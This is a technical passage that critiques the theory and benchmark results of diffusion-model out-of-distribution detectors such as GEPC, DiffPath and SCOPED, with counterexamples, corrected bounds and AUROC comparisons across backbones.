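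Because the right-hand side is zero or negative, this inequality adds nothing to the fact that a length can't be negative. The next line of the proof squares both sides, which is allowed only if neither is negative. For example, 0 ≥ −5 is true, but squaring both sides gives 0 ≥ 25, which is false. The last step replaces the average length of the inconsistency at z with the larger number ρ(x). This would weaken the bound if (m − L) d(x) were positive and large enough, but when m ≤ L it strengthens the bound without justification.

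#### A counterexample

Take inputs with two coordinates and the score field

s(x) = −(x₁, 2x₂).

Let the manifold be the single point 0, and let the transformations be the identity and negation. This satisfies every premise:

- Projecting onto 0 commutes with negation.
- The field changes by at most twice the distance between two inputs, and by exactly twice along the second coordinate, so L = 2.
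- The pull towards 0 has strength (x₁² + 2x₂²)/‖x‖, which is at least ‖x‖ and equals it along the first coordinate, so m = 1.
- The residual at 0 is zero.

At x = (3, 4), which is at distance 5, the score field is (−3, −8). At −x it is (3, 8), and negating this gives (−3, −8) again, so the residual is zero. It is also zero at every other input. But according to the printed bound, the residual at x should be at least (1 − 2)² · 5² = 25.

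This score field is the exact field of an ordinary Gaussian, centred on zero with variances 1 and ½. The example also works when the manifold is a line instead of a single point. Adding a third coordinate x₃ along which the data spread, with −x₃ as the third component of the field, leaves L, m and the residual unchanged.

The printed lower bound fails for every network that satisfies the premises and has inputs far enough from the manifold for the growth premise to apply. A field that never changes by more than twice the distance between two inputs also never changes by more than ten times that distance, so L = 10 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the example too. With L = 10, the lower bound on the residual is 81 d², but the same proposition's upper bound with L = 2 is 32 d². Increasing L further makes the lower bound arbitrarily large, although the residual itself does not change.

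#### Possible repairs

The usual way to make such a squared inequality valid is to replace the bracket with zero whenever it's negative, but the paper doesn't do this. The bracket is never positive, so with this change the bound would be true but would only guarantee that the average residual is at least zero.

We also can't assume that m exceeds L, because that would contradict the other premises. The appendix doesn't make this assumption. Its derivation of m for a trained network halves the ideal rate to allow for the network's error, which moves m further below L.

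*Landing with the Score* (2025) shows that as the noise vanishes, x + σ_t² s(x) approaches the nearest point on the manifold, and its derivative approaches that of the projection. On the manifold, the score field therefore changes at a rate of about 1/σ_t² in directions off the manifold and hardly at all along it, which makes both m and L close to 1/σ_t². So in the setting that best supports the growth premise, (m − L)² is close to zero, and even the printed formula would guarantee almost nothing.

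Suppose the field off the manifold is the field at π(x) plus a pull back to the manifold, −c(x − π(x)). If the projection commutes with T, the pull on a flipped image equals the flipped pull on the original, so the two cancel in the residual however strong the pull is. Under the commuting premise, GEPC therefore cannot detect the part of the score field that the growth premise describes.

The argument would work if it assumed the asymmetry directly. Let δ(x) = s(x) − s(π(x)) be the change in the field on leaving the manifold, and suppose that, on average over T, ‖T⁻¹δ(Tx) − δ(x)‖² is at least c² d(x)² for some positive c. The triangle inequality then gives a valid lower bound of (c·d(x) − ρ(x))² wherever c·d(x) is larger than ρ(x). But this assumes most of what the proposition was supposed to show, which is that the network becomes less consistent as inputs move away from the source.

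That may well be true of many networks. Tolooshams and colleagues report that ordinary trained networks tend to be less equivariant on corrupted inputs than on natural ones, and they treat this as an observed property that only some networks have. They add that a network with the symmetry built into its architecture can't separate the two kinds of input this way, because its residual stays low everywhere. The counterexample has the same structure, and so does the exact score field of any source distribution that the transformations leave unchanged. If the source is symmetric, any increase in the residual away from it comes from the network's errors, so reducing those errors may make detection worse.

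#### A bound that doesn't use distance

The same paper has another lower bound, which applies to the average over a whole set of outliers. Let A be the average residual of the outliers' own exact score field ∇ log p_t, and let E be the average residual of the network's error, s − ∇ log p_t, both over noised outliers. Then

average residual on outliers ≥ (√A − √E)².

The paper's formula for E also needs an easy correction, because it compares the error at Tx with the error at x without first transforming it back. As printed, the bound fails for one-dimensional outliers from N(0, 1) and a network that has learned −2x. The network is equivariant under negation, so its residual is zero, but the formula gives a lower bound of 2. Adding the missing step makes both E and the bound zero.

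The corrected bound guarantees a residual when the outliers and the network's error on them are both asymmetric, but to different degrees. For an equivariant network the two degrees are always equal, so the guarantee vanishes, as it should. The bound doesn't involve the source manifold, so it doesn't support distance as an explanation. It also requires the exact score field of the outliers, which nobody has for real images. The more modest claim in the paper's lay summary, that consistency "can break" for unusual inputs, needs neither bound.

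### The separation condition

Rouzoumka and colleagues combine the two bounds of Proposition 4.3 into a condition for good detection. If the residual on the manifold is negligible, the average residual of the reference data is at most 8L² E_q[d²]. The lower bound, if it held, would put that of the outliers at no less than (m − L)² E_p[d²]. Here E_q and E_p are averages over noised reference images and noised outliers. The outliers' average is then sure to be the larger one if

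E_q[d²] / E_p[d²] < (m/L − 1)² / 8.

The paper leaves out the 8 and uses "much less than" instead. Either way, the reference data must lie much closer to the *source* manifold than the outliers do. Because m/L is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side can't exceed 1/8, so the root-mean-square distance of the reference data must be below about 35% of the outliers'. With m/L = ½, as in the counterexample, the limit is 18%.

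The condition also depends on m in the wrong direction. It's easiest to meet when m is close to zero, so that the score field hardly grows with distance from the manifold, and impossible to meet when m = L.

In the running case, the condition requires CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles to be nearly three times closer to faces than house numbers are, which isn't obvious. If they are, the condition must fail when house numbers become the reference and CIFAR-10 the outliers, because the swap inverts the ratio. GEPC works about equally well in both directions (AUROC 0.842 and 0.880), so distance from the faces can't explain both results.

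Noise makes the condition even harder to meet. If M is the surface of clean source images scaled by a_t, noise pushes every input off it. If about 3,000 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions are perpendicular to the surface, noise adds about 3,000σ_t² to the squared distance from M for both reference images and outliers.

| Noise variance σ_t² | Squared distance due to noise | Clean distance that outliers need |
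|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.19 | 570 | 70 |

The last column assumes that the clean reference images lie exactly on the surface and uses the most generous limit, 1/8. For comparison, no image with pixel values between −1 and 1 is more than about 55 from a uniform mid-grey one. At the higher of these two noise levels, which is still fairly light, the condition is practically impossible to meet. Defining M as the region where the *noised* source images lie would remove this common term, but the low-noise results would no longer apply, because they describe a pull towards a thin surface and this region is a thick shell with nearly as many dimensions as the image space.

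Even if the condition held, it would only establish which group has the larger average residual, while AUROC depends on how individual images rank. Suppose every reference image has a residual of 1, 90% of outliers have a residual of 0, and the other 10% have a residual of 100. The outliers' average is ten times the reference average, but the AUROC is 0.1.

Even a valid lower bound on the residual wouldn't show that the detection score keeps growing with distance, because GEPC by default divides each residual by the squared size of the score field at x. Under the growth premise, the size of the field also grows with distance, at a rate of at least m once x is far away. Dividing the residual's upper bound by (m·d)² leaves roughly 8L²/m², which doesn't depend on distance.

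### Which premises can be measured

The residual on source images is the simplest to check, because GEPC can run on held-out images from the backbone's source distribution without estimating the manifold.

**The Lipschitz constant** L can also be estimated, but only from below. L is at least the largest ratio of score difference to input distance found among many pairs of inputs, and an untested pair might give a larger one. *Expressivity of Bi-Lipschitz Normalizing Flows* (2026) plots Lipschitz constants of score networks trained on small artificial datasets. They approach 1 at high noise, as they should when the data have become standard Gaussian noise, and can become very large near zero noise if the data density has sharp edges. A low training loss does not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant. *Convergence of Deterministic and Stochastic Diffusion-Model Samplers* (2025) points out that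 a network can approximate the exact field well on average and still have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The distance d and the growth rate m can be measured close to the manifold. *Landing with the Score* shows that the denoising step x + σ_t² s(x) estimates the nearest point on the manifold, so σ_t²‖s(x)‖ estimates the distance. This estimate becomes circular for images far from the source, because it relies on the network's output where the accuracy of that output is in doubt. Artificial data with a known manifold would allow a proper test, but not of a network trained on photographs.

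**The commuting premise** has an awkward relationship to the detector. If one takes the denoising step as the projection, then projecting a flipped image, flipping the result back and comparing it with the projection of the original gives a difference of

σ_t² [T⁻¹s(Tx) − s(x)].

Apart from the factor σ_t², this is the quantity whose squared length GEPC reports. So if the network's own projection commuted with the transformations everywhere, GEPC's residual would be zero everywhere. A high residual therefore means that the premise fails for this choice of projection.

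Another option is to skip the premises and measure directly whether the residual rises away from the source. Tolooshams and colleagues did something close to this with several pretrained networks, including the ResNet-50 and CLIP image encoders and the encoder of a latent diffusion model. In each case the inconsistency increased as they added more Gaussian noise to the images. This is decent evidence for a general tendency, but these networks are not score fields, and a noisy photograph departs from the source in a different way than a clean photograph of something else. Diffusion models are also trained on noisy images.

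For score fields, an ablation by Rouzoumka and colleagues is evidence against this argument. They used the face-trained model with faces as the reference, so the source and reference data were the same, and ranked images by the average normalised residual without fitting any reference statistics. The AUROC was below 0.001 against each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which means that almost every face had a *higher* residual than almost every outlier. One likely reason is that faces are upright, so a good face model should respond differently to an upside-down face. Orientation may have less effect on the model's response to a frog, because it was not trained on frogs. The full detector still separates these datasets almost perfectly, because it learns which residuals are usual for the reference data and flags unusually low values as well as unusually high ones.

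## Why far from the source is not the same as outside the reference

GEPC ranked faces in reverse until its score accounted for which residuals are typical of faces. The ranking depends on how a detector converts its statistic into a detection score.

A one-sided detection score is the statistic itself, so a larger value always means more outlying. A two-sided detection score measures how unusual the statistic's value is among reference images, so unusually low values also count as outlying. The one-sided score needs no reference data, but it requires knowing in advance on which side the outliers will fall. One way to choose the side is the distance argument that images farther from the source have larger residuals and are therefore more outlying.

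This is a sensible choice when the source is also the reference. *Geometry over Density* (2026) gives the usual intuition that the score field is accurate for in-distribution images and unreliable for outliers because the model was never trained on them. *EigenScore* argues that another statistic, the posterior covariance, is larger for outliers. This covariance describes how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one. But when a face model is used with CIFAR-10 as the reference, it has been trained on neither the CIFAR-10 images nor the house numbers it should flag, so unfamiliarity to the model doesn't distinguish them.

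### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose the source is N(0, I) and the reference is N(a, I), both in 100 dimensions, with a at distance 10 from the source's centre. Suppose also that the network has learned the source's score field exactly. With negligible noise, the field is −x and the statistic is its squared norm, ‖x‖².

For data from N(c, I), the statistic has mean 100 + ‖c‖² and variance 200 + 4‖c‖². It therefore averages 100 on source data, with a standard deviation of 14, and 200 on reference data, with a standard deviation of 24. The table compares three kinds of outliers with this reference.

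| Outliers | Average statistic | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre at distance 20 from the source's | 500 | near 1 | near 1 |
| The source data themselves | 100 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Centre at distance 10, at right angles to a | 200 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The one-sided rule works in the first row, where the outliers are farther from the source than the reference is. In the second row the outliers are the source data, and the rule ranks nearly all of them as more normal than the reference. In this inversion, the statistic separates the two groups very well, but the rule ranks them in the wrong order. The two-sided rule corrects this because it also flags unusually low values, and a value of 100 is about four standard deviations below the reference average.

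The third row is a collision, because the statistic depends only on distance from the source's centre and so has exactly the same distribution for the outliers and the reference. No rule based on it can beat chance. But the centres of the two groups are 14.1 apart, farther than either is from the source, and a detector that measured distance from *a* instead would separate the groups almost perfectly.

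A one-sided AUROC of 0.5 doesn't always indicate a collision, though. If half the outliers come from the first row and half from the second, the one-sided rule ranks the first half correctly and the second half backwards, so its AUROC averages out to 0.5. The two-sided rule still ranks nearly all of them correctly.

The two-sided rule performs worse than the one-sided rule when the direction is known. For outliers centred at distance 12, only slightly farther out than the reference, the one-sided AUROC is about 0.88 and the two-sided AUROC is roughly 0.8. The two-sided rule also treats unusually low reference values as suspicious, although there are no outliers there.

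### Kernel density estimation on reference values

To apply a two-sided rule, a detector has to know how common each value of the statistic is among reference images. Kernel density estimation (KDE) gets this from a sample. It places a narrow Gaussian bump on each of the n observed values T₁, …, Tₙ and averages the bumps:

h(u) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(u; Tᵢ, w²).

Here w, the bandwidth, is the standard deviation of each bump. The detection score of a new image x is −log h(T(x)), which is high when T(x) falls where reference values are rare. This can be above the reference values, below them or in a gap between two clusters.

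Heng and colleagues fit a kernel density estimate (KDE) for DiffPath-1D, the version of DiffPath that uses a single number, and set the bandwidth to 5. Rouzoumka and colleagues fit a separate density for each noise level in GEPC and set the bandwidth from the spread of the reference values. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi et al., 2025) fits a KDE to the statistics of normal validation images. Fitting the density requires no outliers in any of the three methods.

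KDE removes the need to choose a direction, but it can't separate outliers from reference data when their statistics coincide, and two-sided detection scores can be inverted. Suppose the outliers form a tight cluster, N(b, 0.1 I), whose centre b is 13.8 from the source's. Their statistic averages 200, like the reference's, but its standard deviation is only 9, against 24 for the reference. Most outliers then lie where the reference density is highest, so the detector tends to rank them as more typical than reference data, and the two-sided AUROC is about 0.22.

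This also happens with images. In *SCOPED*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested a different statistic on DiffPath's face model, with CIFAR-10 as the reference, CelebA as the outliers and a KDE fitted to CIFAR-10. The AUROC was 0.867 at noise step 300 but 0.280 at step 200. Because the detection score was −log h, an AUROC that low means the faces tended to have values that are common among CIFAR-10 images.

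### What DiffPath's theorem covers

DiffPath's theoretical motivation is a theorem about two distributions, φ and ψ, that undergo the same noising process. Write φ_t and ψ_t for their noised densities, and ε_φ and ε_ψ for the exact noise predictions, each of which is −σ_t times the corresponding score field. Provided that both densities fall off fast enough at large distances, Theorem 1 states that

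KL(φ₀ ‖ ψ₀) = ½ ∫ (g(t)²/σ_t²) E ‖ε_φ(x, t) − ε_ψ(x, t)‖² dt + KL(φ_T ‖ ψ_T),

where x is drawn from φ_t and g(t) sets how quickly the process adds noise. The last term vanishes if both distributions end as standard Gaussian noise. The paper prints the weight as g(t)²/σ_t, but its own definitions give σ_t². The Gaussian example confirms the correction. The divergence between the reference and the outliers at right angles to it is half the squared distance between their centres, which is 100. The corrected formula gives 100, while the printed one gives 67.

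Apart from the units, this is the identity that Shoushtari and colleagues used to estimate the divergence between image collections, with a separate network for each collection. Heng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem isn't immediately useful, because it requires both distributions and a detector has only the reference. In DiffPath, they replace both exact predictions with those of a single network trained on a third distribution, arguing that such a network maps many kinds of images to nearly Gaussian noise.

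This step doesn't follow from the theorem, which compares two fields at the *same* input. If one network's output replaces both fields, the difference inside the integral is zero everywhere, however different the distributions are. That leaves only comparisons of one field's output at *different* inputs, which the theorem doesn't cover. The network's output may well differ between reference images and outliers, but this has to be shown by experiment.

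DiffPath's first statistic also differs from the quantity in the theorem. The statistic uses the norm of each prediction, whereas the theorem involves the norm of the difference between two vectors. By the triangle inequality, two vectors' norms can't differ by more than the norm of their difference. A large difference in norms therefore implies a large difference between the vectors, but the converse doesn't hold. Heng and colleagues infer from the theorem that the norms for reference images and outliers must differ, and they use KDE because the theorem doesn't determine which are higher. They are right that the theorem leaves the direction open, but it doesn't guarantee that the norms differ at all.

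The paper's illustration shows both gaps. It moves samples from two Gaussians, N(a₀, I) and N(a₁, I), towards standard Gaussian noise, using the exact score field of each sample's distribution. The samples move at speed ‖a₀‖e⁻ᵗ or ‖a₁‖e⁻ᵗ. The paper concludes that this statistic distinguishes the distributions better as their centres move apart. But the speeds depend only on how far each centre is from the origin, so if both centres are at distance 10 from the origin in different directions, samples from the two distributions move at the same speed.

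If a single field learned from N(0, I) replaces the two exact fields, no sample moves, because this field exactly cancels the shrinkage in the noising process. The speed is then zero for both Gaussians, wherever their centres are, so this version of the statistic can't separate any two distributions, even those the original version could. This doesn't show that DiffPath's detector fails, because its actual statistics use the predicted noise, which still varies between inputs. It does show that an argument that appears to carry over unchanged can depend heavily on the choice of field.

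### SCOPED's ratio

Barkley and colleagues wanted a statistic with a known normal value. SCOPED divides the squared norm of the score field by the curvature of the log density:

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x), where κ(x) = −Tr(∇s(x)).

The trace adds up how fast each component of the score field changes with its own coordinate. Calculating it exactly for an image would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it from a random direction, which takes about as much as one extra pass through the network.

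This ratio is used because, by a standard identity, the squared norm of a distribution's exact score field equals its curvature when both are averaged over the distribution. In high dimensions both quantities often vary little between samples, so T(x) should be close to 1 for typical data. With N(0, σ² I) in d dimensions, for example, T(x) = ‖x‖²/(dσ²), which is close to 1 on the thin shell that holds nearly all the samples.

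The distribution in this identity is the source, because the network has learned the source's score field. In the 100-dimensional example the curvature is 100 everywhere, so T averages 1 for the source, 2 for the reference and 2 for the outliers at right angles to the reference. Dividing by the curvature only changes the units, so all the AUROCs in the table stay the same. A rule that treats values near 1 as normal would accept the source and reject the reference.

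Barkley and colleagues demonstrated the raw ratio on two simulated robot tasks, in which a humanoid either stands or walks. They trained a separate diffusion model on recorded movements from each task. For each model, the ratio was close to 1 on its own task and higher and more scattered on the other. The one-sided reading works here because the source is also the reference.

SCOPED nevertheless warns that raw values are not universally calibrated across datasets, noise levels or models, which makes a fixed threshold unreliable. The identity explains this problem, although the robot example doesn't demonstrate it. The expected value of 1 requires data from the source and an accurate score field at the chosen noise level, and a CIFAR-10 image run through a face model doesn't reliably meet either condition. SCOPED therefore fits a KDE to the ratio on reference data at two noise levels and takes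 the larger of the two detection scores. The ratio then doesn't need to be near 1 for normal data, as long as it differs between reference images and outliers.

SCOPED also multiplies the ratio by the sign (+1 or −1) of the sum of the score field's components. Barkley and colleagues add the sign because squaring the norm discards the field's direction. It improved their average result, but its effect varied a lot between datasets. With faces as the reference and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, adding it raised the AUROC from 0.602 to 0.924. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it lowered the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.468. Extra information can therefore make a two-sided detector worse. KDE measures how common a value is among reference images, but that value may also be common among outliers.

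### CIFAR-10 and its negatives

DiffPath-1D fails to tell CIFAR-10 from its negatives (AUROC 0.500) because both get the same values of its statistic, √(Σ_t ‖∂_t ε_θ‖²), which stays the same if the predicted noise changes sign along the whole path.

The two paths are exact mirror images for the field −x, because it changes sign when x does. A network trained on photographs needn't have this symmetry, since photographs and their negatives aren't equally common. The measured AUROC suggests that the network is close enough to symmetric for the statistic to be about the same on both paths.

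DiffPath-6D avoids this collision (AUROC 0.994) because its sums of first and third powers change sign when the prediction does. Its mixture of Gaussians makes it two-sided, just as KDE makes the test on the single number two-sided.

The six-number version can also miss outliers. Each number is a sum over every pixel and colour, so it doesn't depend on where in the image a value occurs. In the 100-dimensional example, suppose half of the components of a are +1 and half are −1, which still puts the reference's centre at distance 10, and the outliers' centre is at −a. With the field −x, every sum of powers has the same distribution for both groups, because reversing the signs of a only rearranges its components. The sums therefore can't separate the groups, although their centres are 20 apart.

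Using more numbers doesn't always help, either. With an ImageNet-trained backbone, the single-number version scored 0.965 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.856 for the six-number version.

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* that any statistic that sometimes gives the same value to different reference images will miss some changes in distribution. They construct two new distributions by moving probability between images that share a value. This leaves the statistic's distribution unchanged, so a test based on it flags the new data no more often than it flags reference data.

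The paper uses this to argue against detectors that rely on a single number, and its own method, DISC, computes several statistics at several noise levels. But the proof also applies to a list of numbers of any length, as long as different images can share the same list. The distributions constructed in the proof contain the same images as the reference in different proportions, so they aren't out-of-distribution under the definition of Zhang and colleagues. The practical danger is that entirely different data, such as the negatives, can have the same statistics as the reference.

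In experiments with CIFAR-10 as the reference, Jaziri and colleagues also found that several common detectors separated each kind of outlier from the reference well, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. Such a detector's score can be used to reject an image, but not to tell whether the image is corrupted or belongs to a new class.

### A face model with faces as outliers

The most direct test of the distance argument on images is to use the source data as the outliers, as in the second row of the table. Rouzoumka and colleagues did this with GEPC, using the face-trained backbone with CIFAR-10 as the reference and CelebA as the outliers. The published one-sided AUROC is 0.999. Under the distance argument, it would be near 0, because faces should be closest to the source manifold and so have the lowest residuals.

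One natural explanation is that the residual was inverted and the two-sided calibration corrected it. The main results do appear to come from KDE, since they agree with the paper's KDE runs to within 0.003 on every pair of datasets. But the paper also reports AUROCs for the uncalibrated statistic, where a higher residual simply means more outlying:

| Reference | Outliers | Uncalibrated AUROC | AUROC with KDE |
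|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.136 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.538 | 0.556 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.911 | 0.879 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.9996 |

The uncalibrated AUROC is also 0.999 with faces as the outliers, so KDE does not explain the high score. The faces had higher residuals than nearly all CIFAR-10 images, even though the network had trained on faces, so there was no inversion to correct. The paper also reports 0.999 for two other calibrations, one based on standard deviations from the reference mean and one on a joint Gaussian over noise levels.

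On this backbone, house numbers tend to have the lowest residuals and faces the highest, with the two CIFAR collections in between. If distance from the source determined the order, faces would have the lowest residuals. These residuals are divided by the squared size of the score field, so some of the difference could come from the divisor instead of the inconsistency itself. But the detector uses these normalized residuals, and their order contradicts the one-sided prediction.

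KDE makes a large difference elsewhere in the table. House numbers usually have lower residuals than CIFAR-10 images, which is why the uncalibrated AUROC is 0.136. Reversing the score's direction would raise it to 0.864, slightly better than KDE, but would lower the result for faces from 0.999 to 0.001. With CIFAR-10 as the reference, outliers occur on both sides, so no one-sided rule can detect both kinds. KDE detects both, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which will appear.

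The table also shows that the two-sided rule can make detection worse. With SVHN as the reference, the outliers tend to have higher residuals, as the one-sided rule assumes, and switching to the two-sided KDE rule lowers the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.879. The residuals barely separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.56 under every calibration.

In their later work on internal snapshots, Rouzoumka and colleagues use the backbone to turn images into features, and no longer to determine what belongs to the backbone's source. They define outliers relative to a reference collection. Their detector divides each feature's squared deviation from its reference mean by that feature's reference variance, then averages the results.

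This detection score, computed from the 100 components of the score field in the Gaussian example, averages 1 for the reference, 2 for the source data and 3 for the outliers at right angles. It orders them by their distance from the reference and resolves the collision. The network and score field are the same as before, so the collision came from reducing the field to its length. However, the new detection score still treats a smaller total deviation as more normal. Outliers from N(a, 0.81 I), which are centred on the reference but less spread out, average 0.81 and give an AUROC of about 0.15.

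## Diffusion detectors when the source data or the model family changes

The most direct way to measure a backbone's effect is to change only its training data and keep the detector, reference images and outliers fixed. Heng and colleagues did this with the six-number version of DiffPath, using four diffusion models trained separately on CelebA, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, and a network with random weights. They tested each backbone on the same twelve pairs of reference and outlier datasets. CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA each served as the reference, and the outliers were the other two plus CIFAR-100 and Textures.

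### Five backbones for one detector

The last column gives the published averages. Each of the other columns averages the four published AUROCs for one reference.

| Backbone's training data | CIFAR-10 as reference | SVHN as reference | CelebA as reference | All twelve pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.830 | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.724 | 0.969 | 0.866 | 0.853 |
| ImageNet | 0.695 | 0.958 | 0.899 | 0.850 |
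| SVHN | 0.669 | 0.992 | 0.853 | 0.838 |
| None (random weights) | 0.403 | 0.605 | 0.495 | 0.501 |

Heng and colleagues conclude that training on the reference data helps but isn't necessary. In the SVHN and CelebA columns, the best backbone is the one trained on the reference data, which fits this conclusion. The CIFAR-10 column doesn't fit, because the face model beats the model trained on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of that gap comes from the pairing with CelebA as the outliers, where the CIFAR-10 model has an AUROC of 0.484 and the face model 0.897.

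The SVHN and ImageNet models are also at chance on this pairing, at 0.482 and 0.502. Of the four trained backbones, only the one trained on the faces, the outliers here, separates them from CIFAR-10. This is hard to exploit because someone choosing a backbone doesn't usually know which outliers will appear. It also goes against the usual intuition that a detector needs a network trained on normal data. DiffPath's fitted density flags any unusual values, so a distinctive response to the outliers works as well as a distinctive response to the reference data.

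Faces appear in six of the twelve pairings, which favours the face model. On the six pairings without faces, it averages 0.883, slightly below the CIFAR-10 model's 0.888 but above the SVHN model's 0.861 and the ImageNet model's 0.857. The face model's lead in the overall average therefore comes from the choice of test sets and does not show that face photographs are a better source in general.

The ImageNet model works on images of 64 by 64 pixels and the others on 32 by 32, so comparing them changes the resolution as well as the source data. Each source also has only one trained model, so the variation in the figures between training runs is unknown.

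The team reads the untrained network's average AUROC of 0.501 as random guessing, but its individual results range from 0.310 for CIFAR-10 against Textures to 0.693 for SVHN against CIFAR-100. The AUROC is 0.338 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.665 with the roles swapped. One would expect this pattern if SVHN's house numbers produced a narrow range of values inside the broader range produced by CIFAR-10. Even random weights give statistics that differ between datasets, and the deviations above and below 0.5 happen to cancel in the average. Training still makes a large difference, since all four trained models average at least 0.838.

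How much the source matters also depends on the statistic. With the single-number version of DiffPath, the face model averages 0.822 and the ImageNet model 0.806, a gap of 0.016 instead of 0.081. For some pairings, the ImageNet model scores higher. With faces as the reference and house numbers as the outliers, the single-number version scores 0.666 with the face model and 0.991 with the ImageNet model, while the six-number version scores 1.00 with the face model. A source that works well with one statistic can therefore work poorly with another, even when it is also the reference.

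Taking more steps along the path towards noise didn't help either. When Heng and colleagues went from 10 to 50 steps with the face model, the average fell from 0.931 to 0.910. More steps should have improved the detector if it worked because its path closely followed the true one.

### How resizing could have reversed the ranking

Resizing blurred only one of the two datasets when CIFAR-10 was tested against CelebA, which raised the score from 0.502 to 0.999. The same artefact affects the comparison between sources, because only the ImageNet model needs 64-pixel input.

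Heng and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with and without the equal-blurring correction. Scores didn't change for the four pairings in which both datasets start at 32 pixels. With the correction, CIFAR-10 against Textures fell from 0.999 to 0.841, and CelebA against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.998 to 0.807. The average over all twelve pairings fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

ImageNet's uncorrected 0.942 is higher than the face model's 0.931. Without the correction, ImageNet would have looked like the best source, which would have suggested that a large, varied dataset makes the best general-purpose backbone.

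### Does more varied training data help?

Barkley and colleagues looked at variety in simulated robots. Their data come from D4RL, a set of recordings in which each entry holds an observation, an action, the next observation and a reward. For a hopping robot, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant", they used four collections:

- "random", from an untrained controller;
- "medium", from a controller with about a third of expert performance;
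- "expert", from a fully trained controller;
- "medium-replay", everything recorded while the medium controller was learning.

They trained a diffusion model on each collection and used SCOPED to detect data from the others. Detection was nearly perfect for most pairs on the hopper and the walker, and harder on the ant. Medium-replay is the most varied collection, but detectors trained on it consistently did worse than the rest on the hopper and the walker, and helped only in some cases on the ant. The expert collections gave the sharpest separation.

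The team takes this as a warning against assuming that broader coverage makes a better detector. However, it is weak evidence about the choice of backbone, because the training collection apparently also served as the reference, so changing it also changed the task. Medium-replay contains early, nearly random behaviour and later behaviour close to the medium controller's. It therefore overlaps with two of the collections its detector has to flag, and flagging them would be difficult even for an ideal detector.

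On a second set of robot tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, SCOPED separated every pair perfectly, including pairs from controllers that had learned the same task and differed only in their random training seed. Whether a detector should flag that difference depends on what its user counts as normal.

Abdi et al. ran a cleaner test on medical images because they kept the reference fixed. Their detector is related to DiffPath and uses five noise steps. The reference contained some of the cell types in BloodMNIST, a collection of blood-cell images, and the outliers were the remaining cell types.

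| Source | AUROC on BloodMNIST |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.597 |
| All colour collections in MedMNIST, pooled | 0.775 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.886 |
| PathMNIST (tissue under the microscope) | 0.896 |

The PathMNIST model did at least as well as the one trained on the reference collection, but a difference of 0.010 between two single training runs is too small to show that it was better. The pooled result is more informative, because the model trained on the pool, which includes both BloodMNIST and PathMNIST, did worse than the models trained on either alone. Abdi et al. suggest that mixing collections reduces the differences in curvature that their statistic relies on. Alternatively, a network of the same size may learn each collection less well when it has to learn several.

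They report a similar order for chest X-rays, with 0.456 for ImageNet and 0.868 for PathMNIST. It is unclear whether the second figure really comes from PathMNIST, because it also appears in the main results, where the model for greyscale images is described as trained on TissueMNIST.

Across six medical benchmarks, reusing one pretrained medical model instead of retraining for each reference raised the average AUROC for near outliers from 0.778 to 0.833. It lowered the average for far outliers, which came from entirely different collections, from 0.983 to 0.937.

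### Three detectors on face-trained models

SCOPED and GEPC have no equivalent of DiffPath's source ablation on images, but both test a face-trained model on the same nine pairings, which are DiffPath's twelve minus those with Textures. SCOPED uses DiffPath's model, and GEPC uses a CelebA model built with the same public code. Five of the nine pairings contain faces. In the other four, the backbone was trained on neither the reference data nor the outliers, which makes them the strictest cross-backbone tests.

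| Detector | Five pairings with faces | Four without faces | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.974 | 0.848 | 0.918 |
| GEPC | 1.000 | 0.793 | 0.908 |
| SCOPED | 0.963 | 0.805 | 0.892 |

GEPC is almost perfect on dataset pairs that include faces, but it is the weakest of the three detectors on the other pairs. Its overall average of 0.908 is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would work on two unfamiliar datasets. None of the detectors does well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where the best, DiffPath, reaches 0.590.

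The differences in the middle column are no larger than the effect of changing some settings. Rouzoumka and colleagues varied the number of equally weighted noise levels in GEPC. Going from one level to four lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.871 to 0.758, while going from one to two raised the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.756 to 0.891. SCOPED is similarly sensitive. Its average would be 0.944 with the best noise level for each pairing, but choosing those levels requires access to the outliers.

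In the radar test, Rouzoumka and colleagues took GEPC much farther from its source data by applying the LSUN model to radar images of the sea without further training. The residual was low over open water and high over ships and wakes, which shows that a model trained on photographs can give a useful signal on a very different kind of image. It's less clear how much of that signal comes from having learned photographs, because a ship is a compact object on a fairly uniform background, and a simple brightness or edge detector might find it too. Comparing the results with those from such a detector, or from the same network before training, would help settle this.

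### Baselines with the wrong label

GEPC's results table also lists five older diffusion-based detectors under the heading "single CelebA backbone". Two of them use the likelihood, either directly or with a correction for image complexity. MSMA measures the length of the predicted noise at several noise levels and fits a density to those lengths. DDPM-OOD adds noise to an image, reconstructs it and measures the error. LMD hides part of the image and has the model fill it in.

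All 45 AUROCs listed for the five methods, not just the likelihood results, are identical to those in DiffPath's table. Heng and colleagues state that these baselines need a separate model for each reference set. For the two likelihood-based methods, they describe using a public CIFAR-10 model and training their own on SVHN. The figures therefore don't measure how the five methods perform with a single face model. Barkley and colleagues reprint the numbers and credit them to DiffPath, without the misleading heading. In their later paper on feature snapshots, Rouzoumka and colleagues list the figures as coming from models specific to each reference.

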